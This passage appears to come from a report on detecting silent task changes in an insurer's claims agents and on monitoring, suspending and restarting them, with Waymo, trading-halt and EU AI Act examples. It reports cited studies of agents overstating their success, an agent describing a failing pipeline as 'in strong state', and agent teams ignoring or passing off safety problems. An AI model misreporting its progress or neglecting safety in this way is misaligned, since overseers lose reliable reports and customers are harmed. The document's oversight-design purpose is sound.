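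The insurer can't detect a change in the task just by counting the claims that make the agent hesitate. An agent may be unsure about lost suitcases every week for ten years although nothing about the task has changed. An agent that applies an outdated hotel limit may have no doubts about any claim.

### Why an agent can miss a change

Some changes are undetectable from a single claim, however capable the model is. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeCouncil*, prove this for an agent that relies on a stored fact. If a case looks the same whether or not the fact is still true, an agent that considers only the case and the stored fact must lose, on average, at least

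*pq*Δ

per case. Here *p* is the share of cases that look identical in both situations, *q* is how often the less common situation applies, and Δ is the cost of a mistake. Suppose 6% of the insurer's claims fall between a higher and a lower hotel limit, the lower limit applies a quarter of the time, and a mistake costs $200. The minimum loss is 0.06 × 0.25 × $200, or $3 a claim, which comes to $3,000 a week. The agent can avoid it only by getting more information, such as the current limit or the results of earlier decisions.

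An agent that starts every claim afresh has no earlier results to consult. The insurer may also run 20 copies of the agent, each deciding 50 claims a week. If a change affects 20 claims a week, a typical copy will handle only one of them.

An agent can also notice that something has changed without working out what. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on computer tasks in which something had changed without notice. For example, the folder where the agent expected to save its work might be read-only. On one set of tasks, the average success rate fell from 84% to 53%. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised in about 80% of attempts that something had changed, but Grok-4.20 worked out the cause in only 55%, while GPT-5.5 did so in 79%. Telling the agents what had changed recovered 72% of the lost performance on average.

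An agent's report that "the folder won't accept files" may be useful to someone else even if the agent can't explain why. An outdated limit produces no error message, so the agent has less to report.

### Checking premises

The most direct approach is to re-read the source just before deciding, as Claude Opus 5 did without a reminder in the insurance test by Kadu and colleagues. But a claims agent relies on dozens of facts, and if it can't re-read them all for every claim, it has to choose which ones to check.

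Agents seem to choose badly which remembered facts to check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) gave six recent models a business problem, six remembered facts and the chance to look up the sources of two. One fact was that a discount had lost customers and should never be used again, but a later record had withdrawn that ban. The agents looked up that fact's source in about one run in five, and 77% of their decisions followed the outdated ban. When Nakayashiki reserved one of the two lookups for that source, 145 of 150 decisions matched the current record, up from 34.

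Showing the date of the latest record beside each fact made no clear difference. In a later experiment, a one-sentence instruction to prioritize facts that restrict an option raised the share of up-to-date decisions by 89 percentage points. The scenarios were artificial, and the instruction suited them because the outdated fact was a restriction. It would suit the insurer too, since many of its costly premises are limits and exclusions.

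Customers can also introduce outdated premises. A customer might write, "Since you pay up to $400 for a lost bag, please send me the full amount," after the limit has fallen to $300. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,200 questions about people whose circumstances had changed, including questions that assumed the old circumstances still held. The best model answered 55% of all the questions correctly, and models often accepted an outdated assumption when a question contained one. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

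A program can compare versions without relying on the agent's judgement. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (Wu and Canedo, 2026) describes a server that sends a version number for each data table with every response, along with a short code that changes whenever the rules connecting the tables change. If a number differs from the one the agent saw earlier, the program deletes the remembered facts that depend on that table. Wu and Canedo tested this in about 9,400 runs with a billing service and a recipe service, and the version comparison never failed.

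However, when a change to one row made the program delete everything from the same table, five of the seven models no longer got any of the affected requests right at the first attempt. The insurer should therefore record which clause each remembered fact comes from, so that a new baggage limit doesn't make the agent discard what it knows about missed connections. Storing accurate facts didn't ensure that a model used them. Claude Haiku 4.5 always applied the stored corrections at the first attempt, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so at most 11% of the time, because it tended not to add fields that the original request lacked.

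Version numbers also miss changes that nobody records. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same queries to software tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began to give different answers while every server's version number stayed the same. The insurer could also ask each week for the delays of the same ten old flights. That would reveal a change in the old records, but not a new method of measurement that the supplier applies only to new flights. To catch that, the agent needs a second source, such as the airline's own arrival times. In *RIVA* (2026), a system that looks for unintended changes in computer settings must check the same property with different tools before an agent reaches a conclusion.

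### Expiry dates

When the insurer can't check a fact continuously, it can set a date after which the agent must stop trusting it. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, give a formula for how doubt about a fact should grow:

*q*(*t* + Δ) = *q*∞ + (*q*(*t*) − *q*∞)*e*^(−κΔ)

Here *q* is the chance that the fact is wrong, Δ is the time since the agent last updated that chance, κ is the sum of the rates at which the fact becomes wrong and becomes right again, and *q*∞ is the share of time it is wrong in the long run. Suppose strikes at an airport begin at a rate of one per ten normal weeks and last two and a half weeks on average. Then κ is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 per week and *q*∞ is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. A week after the agent confirms that the airport is working normally, there is an 8% chance that it no longer is. After four weeks the chance is 17%, and because strikes end, it never exceeds 20%.

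Checking a fact is most valuable when the agent is undecided about whether to use it. Suppose using an outdated fact costs $200, needlessly sending the claim to staff costs $8, and *q* is the probability that the fact is outdated. Knowing whether the fact is outdated is then worth the smaller of 200*q* and 8(1 − *q*) dollars. That is $2 when *q* is 1%, about $7.70 when *q* is 4%, and $4 when *q* is 50%. At 50% the agent should already be sending the claim to staff, so a check can save only the cost of an unnecessary review.

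ERRAND's agent worked in simulated worlds where facts changed without notice. When it did no checking, it succeeded on 86% of the relevant steps while its stored facts were true, but on only 6% after they had changed. An agent that re-checked eagerly, with no limit, spent 71% of its steps on checks but did 4.5 percentage points worse than an agent that had a limited budget and chose its checks by their value. With no limit, the agent that chose checks by their value spent only 11% of its steps on them.

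An agent also partly checks the facts it uses constantly, because it sees what happens when it relies on them. The insurer's agent is more likely to miss a change in a rule it applies only twice a year, such as one about surfboards.

The insurer can estimate how often to check from its table of dependencies. If a check costs *c*, silent changes happen λ times a week, and each costs *L* a week until somebody finds it, then checking every *T* weeks costs *c*/*T* + λ*LT*/2 a week on average. The total is lowest when

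*T* = √(2*c*/λ*L*)

The flight data's meaning changes about 0.75 times a year without the agent learning of it, and each change costs the insurer $20,000 a week until someone notices. If comparing a sample with the airlines' own records costs $50, the insurer should do so about every four days. The checks and the remaining errors would together cost about $9,000 a year, compared with $45,000 a year if staff take three weeks to notice each change.

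A fixed expiry date works less well when facts don't change on a regular schedule. Wu and colleagues found that rules based on a fact's age lost their advantage in that case, and *StaleBench* (2026) reports that rules based on timestamps failed on the facts that changed most. Setting different expiry dates for different types of fact helps, but *Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) found that this helped less with stronger models. The insurer should recheck a fact on its expiry date, but not assume that it will stay true until then.

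### Telling change from noise

An agent can also compare what it expects with what it sees. Suppose that for each delay claim it subtracts the delay the customer reported from the delay in the flight data and records the gap. Customers round and misremember, so the gaps vary, but they average about zero. If the supplier starts measuring delays at departure instead of arrival, the gaps will tend to be positive, because flights that leave late often make up some time in the air.

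How far should a new gap change the agent's expectation? The standard answer is the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a quantity that moves and that one can measure only roughly. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, use it to describe learning in people and animals. After each observation, the learner adds a fraction *k* of its error to its old estimate:

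*k* = (*w* + *v*)/(*w* + *v* + *s*)

Here *w* is the learner's current uncertainty about the true average, *v* is volatility and *s* is noise, all measured as variances. The table shows what happens when the agent expects no gap and sees a 20-minute gap.

| Situation | *w* | *v* | *s* | *k* | New estimate of the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly stable and moderately noisy | 20 | 5 | 225 | 0.1 | 2 minutes |
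| More volatile | 20 | 205 | 225 | 0.5 | 10 minutes |
| Noisier | 20 | 5 | 975 | 0.025 | 0.5 minutes |

The agent should learn faster when volatility makes old observations less relevant, and more slowly when noise makes each new observation less informative. If the agent assumes that *v* is zero, *k* shrinks with every claim. After 10,000 claims, a new one would move its estimate by only about 0.01% of the error, so the agent would hardly respond if the supplier changed its method.

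Volatility and noise both produce large errors, but Piray and Daw point out that the errors follow different patterns over time. Suppose the agent keeps its prediction fixed and sees four errors, measured in tens of minutes: +2, −1, +1 and −2. They add up to zero, and multiplying each error by the next gives −2, −1 and −2. Errors of +2, +2, +1 and +2 are only slightly larger in size, but they add up to +7, and the products are 4, 2 and 2. Positive products mean that neighbouring errors have the same sign, as they do when the true average has moved. With noise alone, the next error is as likely to be positive as negative.

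Four errors in the same direction aren't enough to prove a change, because noise alone will produce that one time in eight. Ten in a row in the same direction would happen by luck about one time in 500. The errors must also be independent, so 80 claims from one delayed flight should count as one observation. With those precautions, an ordinary program can add up the errors with a CUSUM chart, without any audits.

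Yu and Dayan's *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (2005) distinguishes expected uncertainty, the known unreliability of a familiar situation, from unexpected uncertainty, which arises when observations suggest that the situation has changed. In *Learning the Value of Information in an Uncertain World* (2007), Behrens and colleagues asked people to choose repeatedly between two options and found that they learned faster when the odds kept switching. This effect may depend on the analysis, because *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* revisited the comparison of stable and volatile periods and found no significant difference with one method.

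Those experiments varied volatility but not noise. In Piray and Daw's simulations, a learner that can't recognise noise mistakes it for change and learns too fast, which they suggest may happen in anxiety. A learner that can't recognise volatility mistakes change for noise and learns too slowly. At the insurer, the first kind of agent would report a new fraud scheme whenever three odd letters arrived, and the second would dismiss a real scheme as bad luck.

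Evidence is mixed on how well language models adapt to change. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) gave models a card-sorting test in which the rule changed without notice, and all but one did significantly better than people. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found slow learning and stubborn choices in simple gambling tasks. When the options were equally good, the models typically corrected only 9% to 22% of each error in their estimates, though slow learning isn't a mistake if the odds are stable. In the card test, the models were told after every match whether they were right. An insurance agent rarely gets such feedback, so the insurer should have a program keep the running totals instead of relying on the agent's impression.

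### The agent's forecast of its own success

If the insurer asks an agent how likely it is to succeed, the answer may be far too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the first agent's solution worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the solutions worked. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77% against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 61% against 27%.

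Doubts during the work were no more informative. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point, but it fell about equally on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. An alarm triggered by any drop in confidence would have gone off on 97% of Claude's tasks. Asking the judging agent to look for faults reduced its overconfidence, but GPT's forecasts fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions. Newer models are better calibrated in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, so overconfidence has probably decreased since.

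Training can improve these forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating a confidence close to the eventual result, which counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward was

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is the result. If the true chance of success is 70%, the agent gets the highest average reward by saying 70%. Before training, the model's confidence was barely better than chance at separating successes from failures in three simulated environments. Afterwards it ranked a step from a successful attempt above one from a failed attempt 68% to 85% of the time.

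Part of that improvement came from how far along the agent was. A simple formula that used only the number of steps and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained model in two of the three environments. In further tests, the trained agent was good at recognising which tasks it would fail, but much worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. Recognising those tasks could still help the insurer find types of claim the agent can't handle. But a forecast learned under last quarter's terms may be wrong under this quarter's, for the same reasons the decisions may be.

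Agents can also explain away evidence that their whole approach is failing. In one run in *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent wrote that its "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the standard method's was 3,395. Agents in that study tended to blame poor results on settings or too little training time before they questioned the method. A claims agent might similarly blame a series of successful appeals on unusual customers.

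The insurer should therefore compare the agent's forecasts with the audits. If the agent predicts one mistake in 50 audited claims and the auditors find five, the agent has either been very unlucky or misjudged the task. An outside monitor may also be able to use information the agent doesn't state. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity predicted success far more reliably than the text it wrote did. An insurer that rents its model usually can't see that activity, but the supplier could.

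### Pooling reports from many copies

The insurer can turn a weak signal from one copy into a strong one by adding up the reports from all 20. Suppose each copy reports something odd about half the claims that a change affects and about 0.2% of other claims. In a normal week, the copies together send two reports. If a change affects 20 claims a week, they send about 12. An alarm set at seven reports a week would go off by chance about once in 220 weeks and would catch the change in its first week 95% of the time. After the change, a single copy would send only about one report every two weeks, so it would take much longer to find the pattern alone.

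Amazon uses a similar method with an agent that diagnoses equipment alarms in its warehouses. The agent used to write new code for every alarm, but *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing much of that code with fixed tools. Each tool gives the same result for the same input, so changes in its output are easier to trace to changes in the data. A separate agent reviews the logs in batches and finds drift that no single run would show. The tools have handled more than 5,000 real alarms, but this part of the paper describes experience with the system and doesn't test under controlled conditions how quickly it detects drift.

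Larger collections of logs need sorting first. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) groups similar steps from many agents' runs so that an analyst can see whether one kind of error has become common. The insurer could count "flight record disagrees with letter" as one group, however each copy words it. Dar warns that old groups can misrepresent new behaviour, so the insurer should also track how many steps fit no group.

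Pooling raises the question of how much of the agent's memory to distrust after an error. If auditors find that one remembered baggage limit is wrong, the agent could stop using that limit or stop trusting everything it remembers about the terms. Kang and colleagues' system keeps two recommendations about whether to use memory, one based on the latest result for the fact in question and the other on the last 32 results across all facts. Each result compares how well the agent did with its memory to how well it would have done without it. The system follows the fact's own record unless the pooled recommendation has worked better over the last eight results. In all 30 test settings, this did better than always following either recommendation. The tests used streams of questions with updated answers, so they show that the method can work, but not how it would perform on insurance claims.

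Copies of the same model with the same outdated terms will make the same mistakes, so 20 reports that all is well may be little better evidence than one. Different models can also share an error. In 87% of cases in Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three models agreed in advance about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Discussion may make the problem worse. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents became more confident as they debated, by about 10 points when the final answer was wrong and 6 when it was right. Each copy should therefore send its observations to the monitor before seeing the others'.

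### Making one monitor responsible

The insurer might divide each claim among several agents, with one reading the documents, another checking the flight and a third deciding the payment. Each could then treat a problem with the overall result as another agent's job.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all using the same Claude model. Both the single agents and the teams had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set two goals that no software could meet together: catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. With three of the five models tested, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 35 to 59 points lower for the teams' software than for a single agent's. With the other two, the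 gap was about 5 points or less.

The teams tested the complete system less often, so they found fewer problems. Agents that did find a problem were more likely to ignore it, justify it or leave it to another agent. Statistically, differences in testing, finding and trying to fix problems accounted for 84% of the gap. Telling programmers that each was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any part of that system, and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

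In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were only 3 to 17 points, and differences in responsibility explained them less well. Srinivasan and colleagues also didn't test whether teams notice changes in their task. But a change in the meaning of the flight data is the same kind of problem, because every agent can follow its instructions and the payments can still be wrong.

The insurer should therefore make one monitor responsible for judging whether the task has changed. Unlike any single claims agent, the monitor has access to all the copies' reports, the tool logs and the audit results. The claims agents should still report what they notice, because only they read every letter closely enough to see, for example, that an airline now describes its delays differently. Much of the monitor can be an ordinary program. If it also uses a language model, it needs its own up-to-date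 copy of the terms.

### A flag that somebody can act on

When the monitor finds a likely change, a flag that lists what has changed would be much more useful to staff than one that only reads "confidence is low". *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory system for programming agents, works this way. If any fact behind an answer is out of date, the system withholds the answer and lists the sources that have changed. The insurer's flag could have five parts, as in this invented example.

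| Part of the flag | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent expected | Customers' reported delays match the flight data on average |
| What it observed | On 34 of 40 flights since Monday, customers reported a shorter delay than the flight data, by 15 minutes on average |
| Which premise is in doubt | The flight data measure delays at arrival |
| Which claims it affects | Claims for delays that the flight data put less than half an hour above the policy's minimum: about 20 a day, with 40 already decided |
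| Who receives it | The manager of the flight-data contract, with a copy to the head of claims |

The example counts flights rather than claims, so that many claims from one flight don't look like strong evidence. If longer and shorter reports were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen less than once in 100,000 times. The first two parts of the flag record facts and the third is a guess, so staff can still use the flag if the agent has misunderstood the cause. For example, the supplier may have changed nothing, and a new claim form may have led customers to give the time they landed instead of the time they reached the gate.

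The flag needs to go to someone with the authority to contact the supplier and correct the agent's information. If it joins the ordinary queue for claims staff, somebody may correct the claim in front of them and leave the faulty premise in place. The agent shouldn't correct the premise itself based on a customer's document, because a forger could then change the rules it follows by describing new ones in a letter.

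If checking a flag takes staff an hour and costs $50, and a true flag saves $40,000 by preventing two weeks of errors in the flight data, the insurer could in theory afford 800 false flags for every true one. But staff would stop reading flags carefully long before that. The monitor should therefore combine all reports about the same premise into one flag and update the number of reports it shows.

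Most of this design is still a proposal. Amazon and others already review logs from many runs of working agents. Researchers have tested version stamps, expiry rules, premise checks and trained forecasts only in simulations or constructed tasks, and none of the studies described here tested the complete flag. The insurer can test the flag before relying on it by making silent changes to a copy of its systems. It should record how many changes the monitor flags, how often the flag identifies the right premise, and how many flags appear in weeks when nothing has changed.

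## Suspending the agent and bringing it back

An alarm is of little use if nobody is free to take over the affected claims. Before the agent starts, the insurer should decide how many claims its staff could take on, who may stop the agent, and what evidence would justify restarting it.

### How much work staff can absorb

Suppose the agent normally escalates 50 of its 1,000 weekly claims, and staff have time to review 100. That capacity looks generous, because chance alone would almost never raise the weekly number from 50 to 100.

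Then a change in the task raises the escalation rate to 40%. Staff receive 400 claims a week but can handle only 100, so the backlog grows by 300 a week. If somebody fixes the problem after two weeks, 600 customers are waiting. Staff can then clear only 50 of those claims a week on top of the normal 50, so they need another 12 weeks to catch up. An annual average would hide the problem, because 50 normal weeks and two bad ones average about 63 escalations a week.

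Suspending the agent completely takes even more staff time. If a review takes 12 minutes, 1,000 reviews take 200 hours, or a full working week for five or six people. An insurer that moved its claims team to other work when it adopted the agent can't hire reviewers at short notice for $8 a claim. It needs people elsewhere in the company who have kept their claims training up to date, or a contract with an outside claims firm.

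### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

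Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities regulator a timeline. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level, and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 cars operating in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

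Suspending the service didn't clear the streets. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The largest number came between 6 and 8 pm. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that it can't easily separate the harm caused by the cars from that caused by the power cut using its records.

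Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If each answer took two minutes, 70 people could give 2,100 answers an hour, which is less than one per car. That is plenty if cars need help rarely and at different times. Outsiders can't check how often cars need help, because none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed the figure, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

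Each confirmation request may have been sensible by itself. Waymo set its confirmation rules early in its deployment and says they had worked in smaller power cuts. But when the environment changes, one cause makes many cases doubtful at once, so abstentions come in clusters. The insurer should therefore plan its staffing around the worst plausible week, when the event that fills the review queue will probably also fill the complaint lines.

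Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer requests. The insurer could use the same idea. If an airline collapses and 350 claims depend on the same question about what the terms cover, the head of claims can answer it once and a program can apply the answer. Reviewing those claims separately would take 70 hours.

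The insurer also needs a default for claims that nobody has time to review. Waymo's default was to wait, which is safe on a quiet street but not in front of an ambulance. Delaying a claim doesn't block anyone, but the customer may need the money. During a backlog, the insurer could pay claims under $50 without review. If one in ten is invalid, the invalid payments cost at most $5 per claim on average, which is less than a review costs. The insurer shouldn't do this for long, because claimants learn which claims get paid without review.

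### Rationing attention among agents

Even with enough staff overall, somebody has to choose which question to answer first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent lacks one piece of information. At every step it can search for that information or work on other parts of its task, and it can also send the person a question.

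Failed searches make further searching less promising. If *p* is the chance that the information is in the records at all, and α is the chance that one search finds it if it is there, then after *k* failures the next search succeeds with probability

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. Once an agent has asked its question and has no other work left, it should keep searching while it waits as long as

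*q*(*k*) · (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*

Here *c* is the cost of a search, η the cost of the person's answer, *w* the cost of each period of delay, and *a* the chance that the person is available in a given period. Suppose a search and a day's delay each cost $1, and an answer costs $8. If staff take four days to answer on average, the agent should give up after three failed searches. If they take 30 days, it should give up after five, because its own searches are more valuable when staff are busier.

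The best order for the questions depends on what else is in the queue. Suppose task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, the person should help with A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should help with B first and let the agent search the records for A's answer, since the search will probably succeed and leave the person free. A fixed priority score for each task can't produce both orders.

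Wang and colleagues' policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking. Most of that gain came from choosing well between searching and asking, because a policy that did so but ignored the other agents had only about 1% higher cost. Accounting for other agents mattered more with 48 tasks, where it lowered the cost by 12%. Wang and colleagues also found that an agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, because it can work while it waits. An insurer that rewards agents for asking fewer questions could therefore slow them down.

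The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that one agent's searches reveal nothing about another's. The second assumption fails when the supplier changes its flight data, because every copy of the agent will search for the old kind of figure and fail for the same reason. After a few such failures, a central program should stop the other copies from searching and send staff one question.

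### The people who take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes the human part of a job harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which tends to include the most difficult cases. People also lose the practice they need for those cases. Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had learned the work by doing it, and that the next generation wouldn't have.

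Some recent evidence supports this. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

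Different skills seem to fade at different rates. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well even when they had rarely practised it, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. For the insurer, this suggests that after a year staff will still know how to fill in a claim form but may be less able to spot letters that look wrong.

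The loss of practice is easy to estimate. If five people used to decide 1,000 claims a week, each saw 200. If they now share 50 audits and 50 escalations a week, each sees 20. Each person used to see a clause that affects 2% of claims four times a week, and now sees it about once every two and a half weeks, assuming the agent escalates such claims no more often than others.

Audits can double as practice if staff decide each claim before they see the agent's answer. The insurer could also switch the agent off for one day a quarter and have staff decide all 200 of that day's claims. Reviews on those four days would cost $6,400 a year. The insurer would also find out, before an airline fails, whether the reserve staff can still log in to the system and work at the expected speed.

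### Narrower scope, approval or full suspension

An agent can be suspended from only part of a task. In June 2026, Waymo filed a recall after 13 incidents involving construction zones and kept its cars off highways until it could update their software, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). The cars continued to work on other streets. Similarly, if the insurer's flight data become doubtful, the insurer can take the agent off delay claims, about 400 of the 1,000 claims, and let it keep handling lost bags.

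| Response | When it fits | Staff work each week | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | The flag shows which claims are affected | 400 reviews for delay claims | The monitoring program or any supervisor |
| Approval of each decision | The cause is unclear, but the agent still gathers documents well | 1,000 approvals | The supervisor on duty |
| Full suspension | Errors appear in unrelated types of claim, or the agent has worked around a check | 1,000 reviews | The supervisor on duty |

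Approval takes a lot of staff time, even though it looks like a mild step. If approving a decision takes half as long as making one, approving 1,000 decisions a week takes 100 hours, five times what the insurer's staff have available. Approval is more useful for a few expensive claims than for the whole task.

The right response also depends on how long claims would wait. Staff are normally cheaper than the agent once its error rate passes 6%. Suppose an insurer has no reserve staff, so a suspension would make claims wait three weeks, and each week costs the insurer $3 a claim in calls and complaints. A staff decision then costs $21 instead of $12, and the agent remains cheaper until its error rate passes 10.5%.

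The supervisor on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking for permission. A needless one-day suspension affects 200 claims and costs $1,600 in reviews. Leaving the agent on for a day when its error rate has jumped from 2% to 20% costs an extra $7,200. So if reserve staff are available, the supervisor should suspend the agent whenever the chance of such a jump is above about 22%. The World Economic Forum's playbook recommends that organisations name the people responsible for an agent, and the insurer can record the supervisor's authority in the same place. The switch should work whatever the agent does, by cutting off its access to the payment system.

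A suspension can also start before anything has gone wrong. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its Bay Area service in November 2026 because of forecasts of a severe storm and exceptionally high tides. The insurer knows the date of each revision to its terms, so it can book extra staff for that week and narrow the agent's scope in advance.

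### Unfinished claims and past decisions

Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done to other systems. Nor does resetting its memory, as El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*. Their recovery program works backwards through an agent's steps, lists the changes the agent made and marks each as reversible or irreversible. If the agent only read information, the program restarts it from an earlier point. If it changed anything, the program hands the case to a person. They also warn that a restarted agent may meet the same trap again. If the insurer restarts its agent without correcting the flight data, the agent will repeat its mistakes.

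Claims that the agent has opened but not decided should go to staff with a list of the steps already taken. Otherwise two people may ask a customer for the same receipt, or pay the claim twice.

Decisions still within the two-day hold are the most urgent because the insurer can stop them cheaply. In the flight-data example, about 20 wrong payments a day are for delays just above the policy's minimum, so the hold contains about 40 of them. Reviewing those 40 claims costs $320 and cancelling the payments costs $400, while letting them go through would cost $8,000.

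For older decisions, the insurer has to work out when the premise was last true, using dated records such as the airline's arrival times. If the supplier changed its method three weeks before the flag, the insurer has already made about 260 wrong payments. Finding them all would cost at least $2,080, and the insurer could recover little from customers who claimed honestly, so it may prefer to seek compensation from the supplier. If the fault had instead made the agent refuse valid claims, the insurer should reopen every one, because those customers are owed the money and many will never appeal.

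### What trading halts show

Stock exchanges have long paused trading when prices move past preset limits. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the end of the day. A 13% fall triggers a second pause on the same terms, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Individual shares have their own limits. For most large companies, the price may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and if it stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

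A five-second pause seems to have helped in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the US market regulators' *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, an automatic halt in trading of S&P 500 futures gave buyers time to return, and prices then stabilised and began to recover. They might have recovered without the pause. In March 2020, the 7% rule stopped trading on four days. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, though its members included the exchanges that run them. The halts stopped prices from falling only briefly, and on 16 March the index still closed down 12%.

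China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced rules under which a 5% fall halted trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the rest of the day. Falling prices triggered both rules on the first day. Three days later the rules closed the market within half an hour of opening, and the regulator withdrew them. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a theoretical model how the prospect of a halt can make one more likely. As prices approach the threshold, investors sell early because they fear being unable to sell later.

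The insurer's staff may react to a suspension threshold, even though claims don't come in faster before a deadline as investors' trades do. If four mistakes in a week will suspend the agent and double everyone's workload, an auditor who has found three may be lenient about the next doubtful decision. The auditors therefore shouldn't report to the manager who gets credit for the agent's savings.

Restarting can also go wrong. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, and some of these stopped again within minutes of reopening. The exchanges later changed the rules so that a pause continues while buy and sell orders are still badly out of balance. A fixed pause gives people time to look at a problem, but it can end before anyone has solved it.

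### What the law requires

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to suspend their use of a high-risk AI system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, though this duty doesn't apply yet. They must also inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. The article also requires them to monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

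These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products, they now begin on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

The Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so an agent that decides small travel claims probably falls outside it. But EU data protection law already applies. When a company makes a decision entirely by machine and it significantly affects someone, that person can usually demand that a human reconsider it. If the agent wrongly refuses many claims, the insurer could therefore face a large number of requests for human review.

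California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that local emergency officials may order driverless cars out of an area by declaring it a temporary restricted zone. No other driverless cars may enter the zone, and a company whose cars don't comply may have its permit restricted or temporarily suspended.

### Conditions for return

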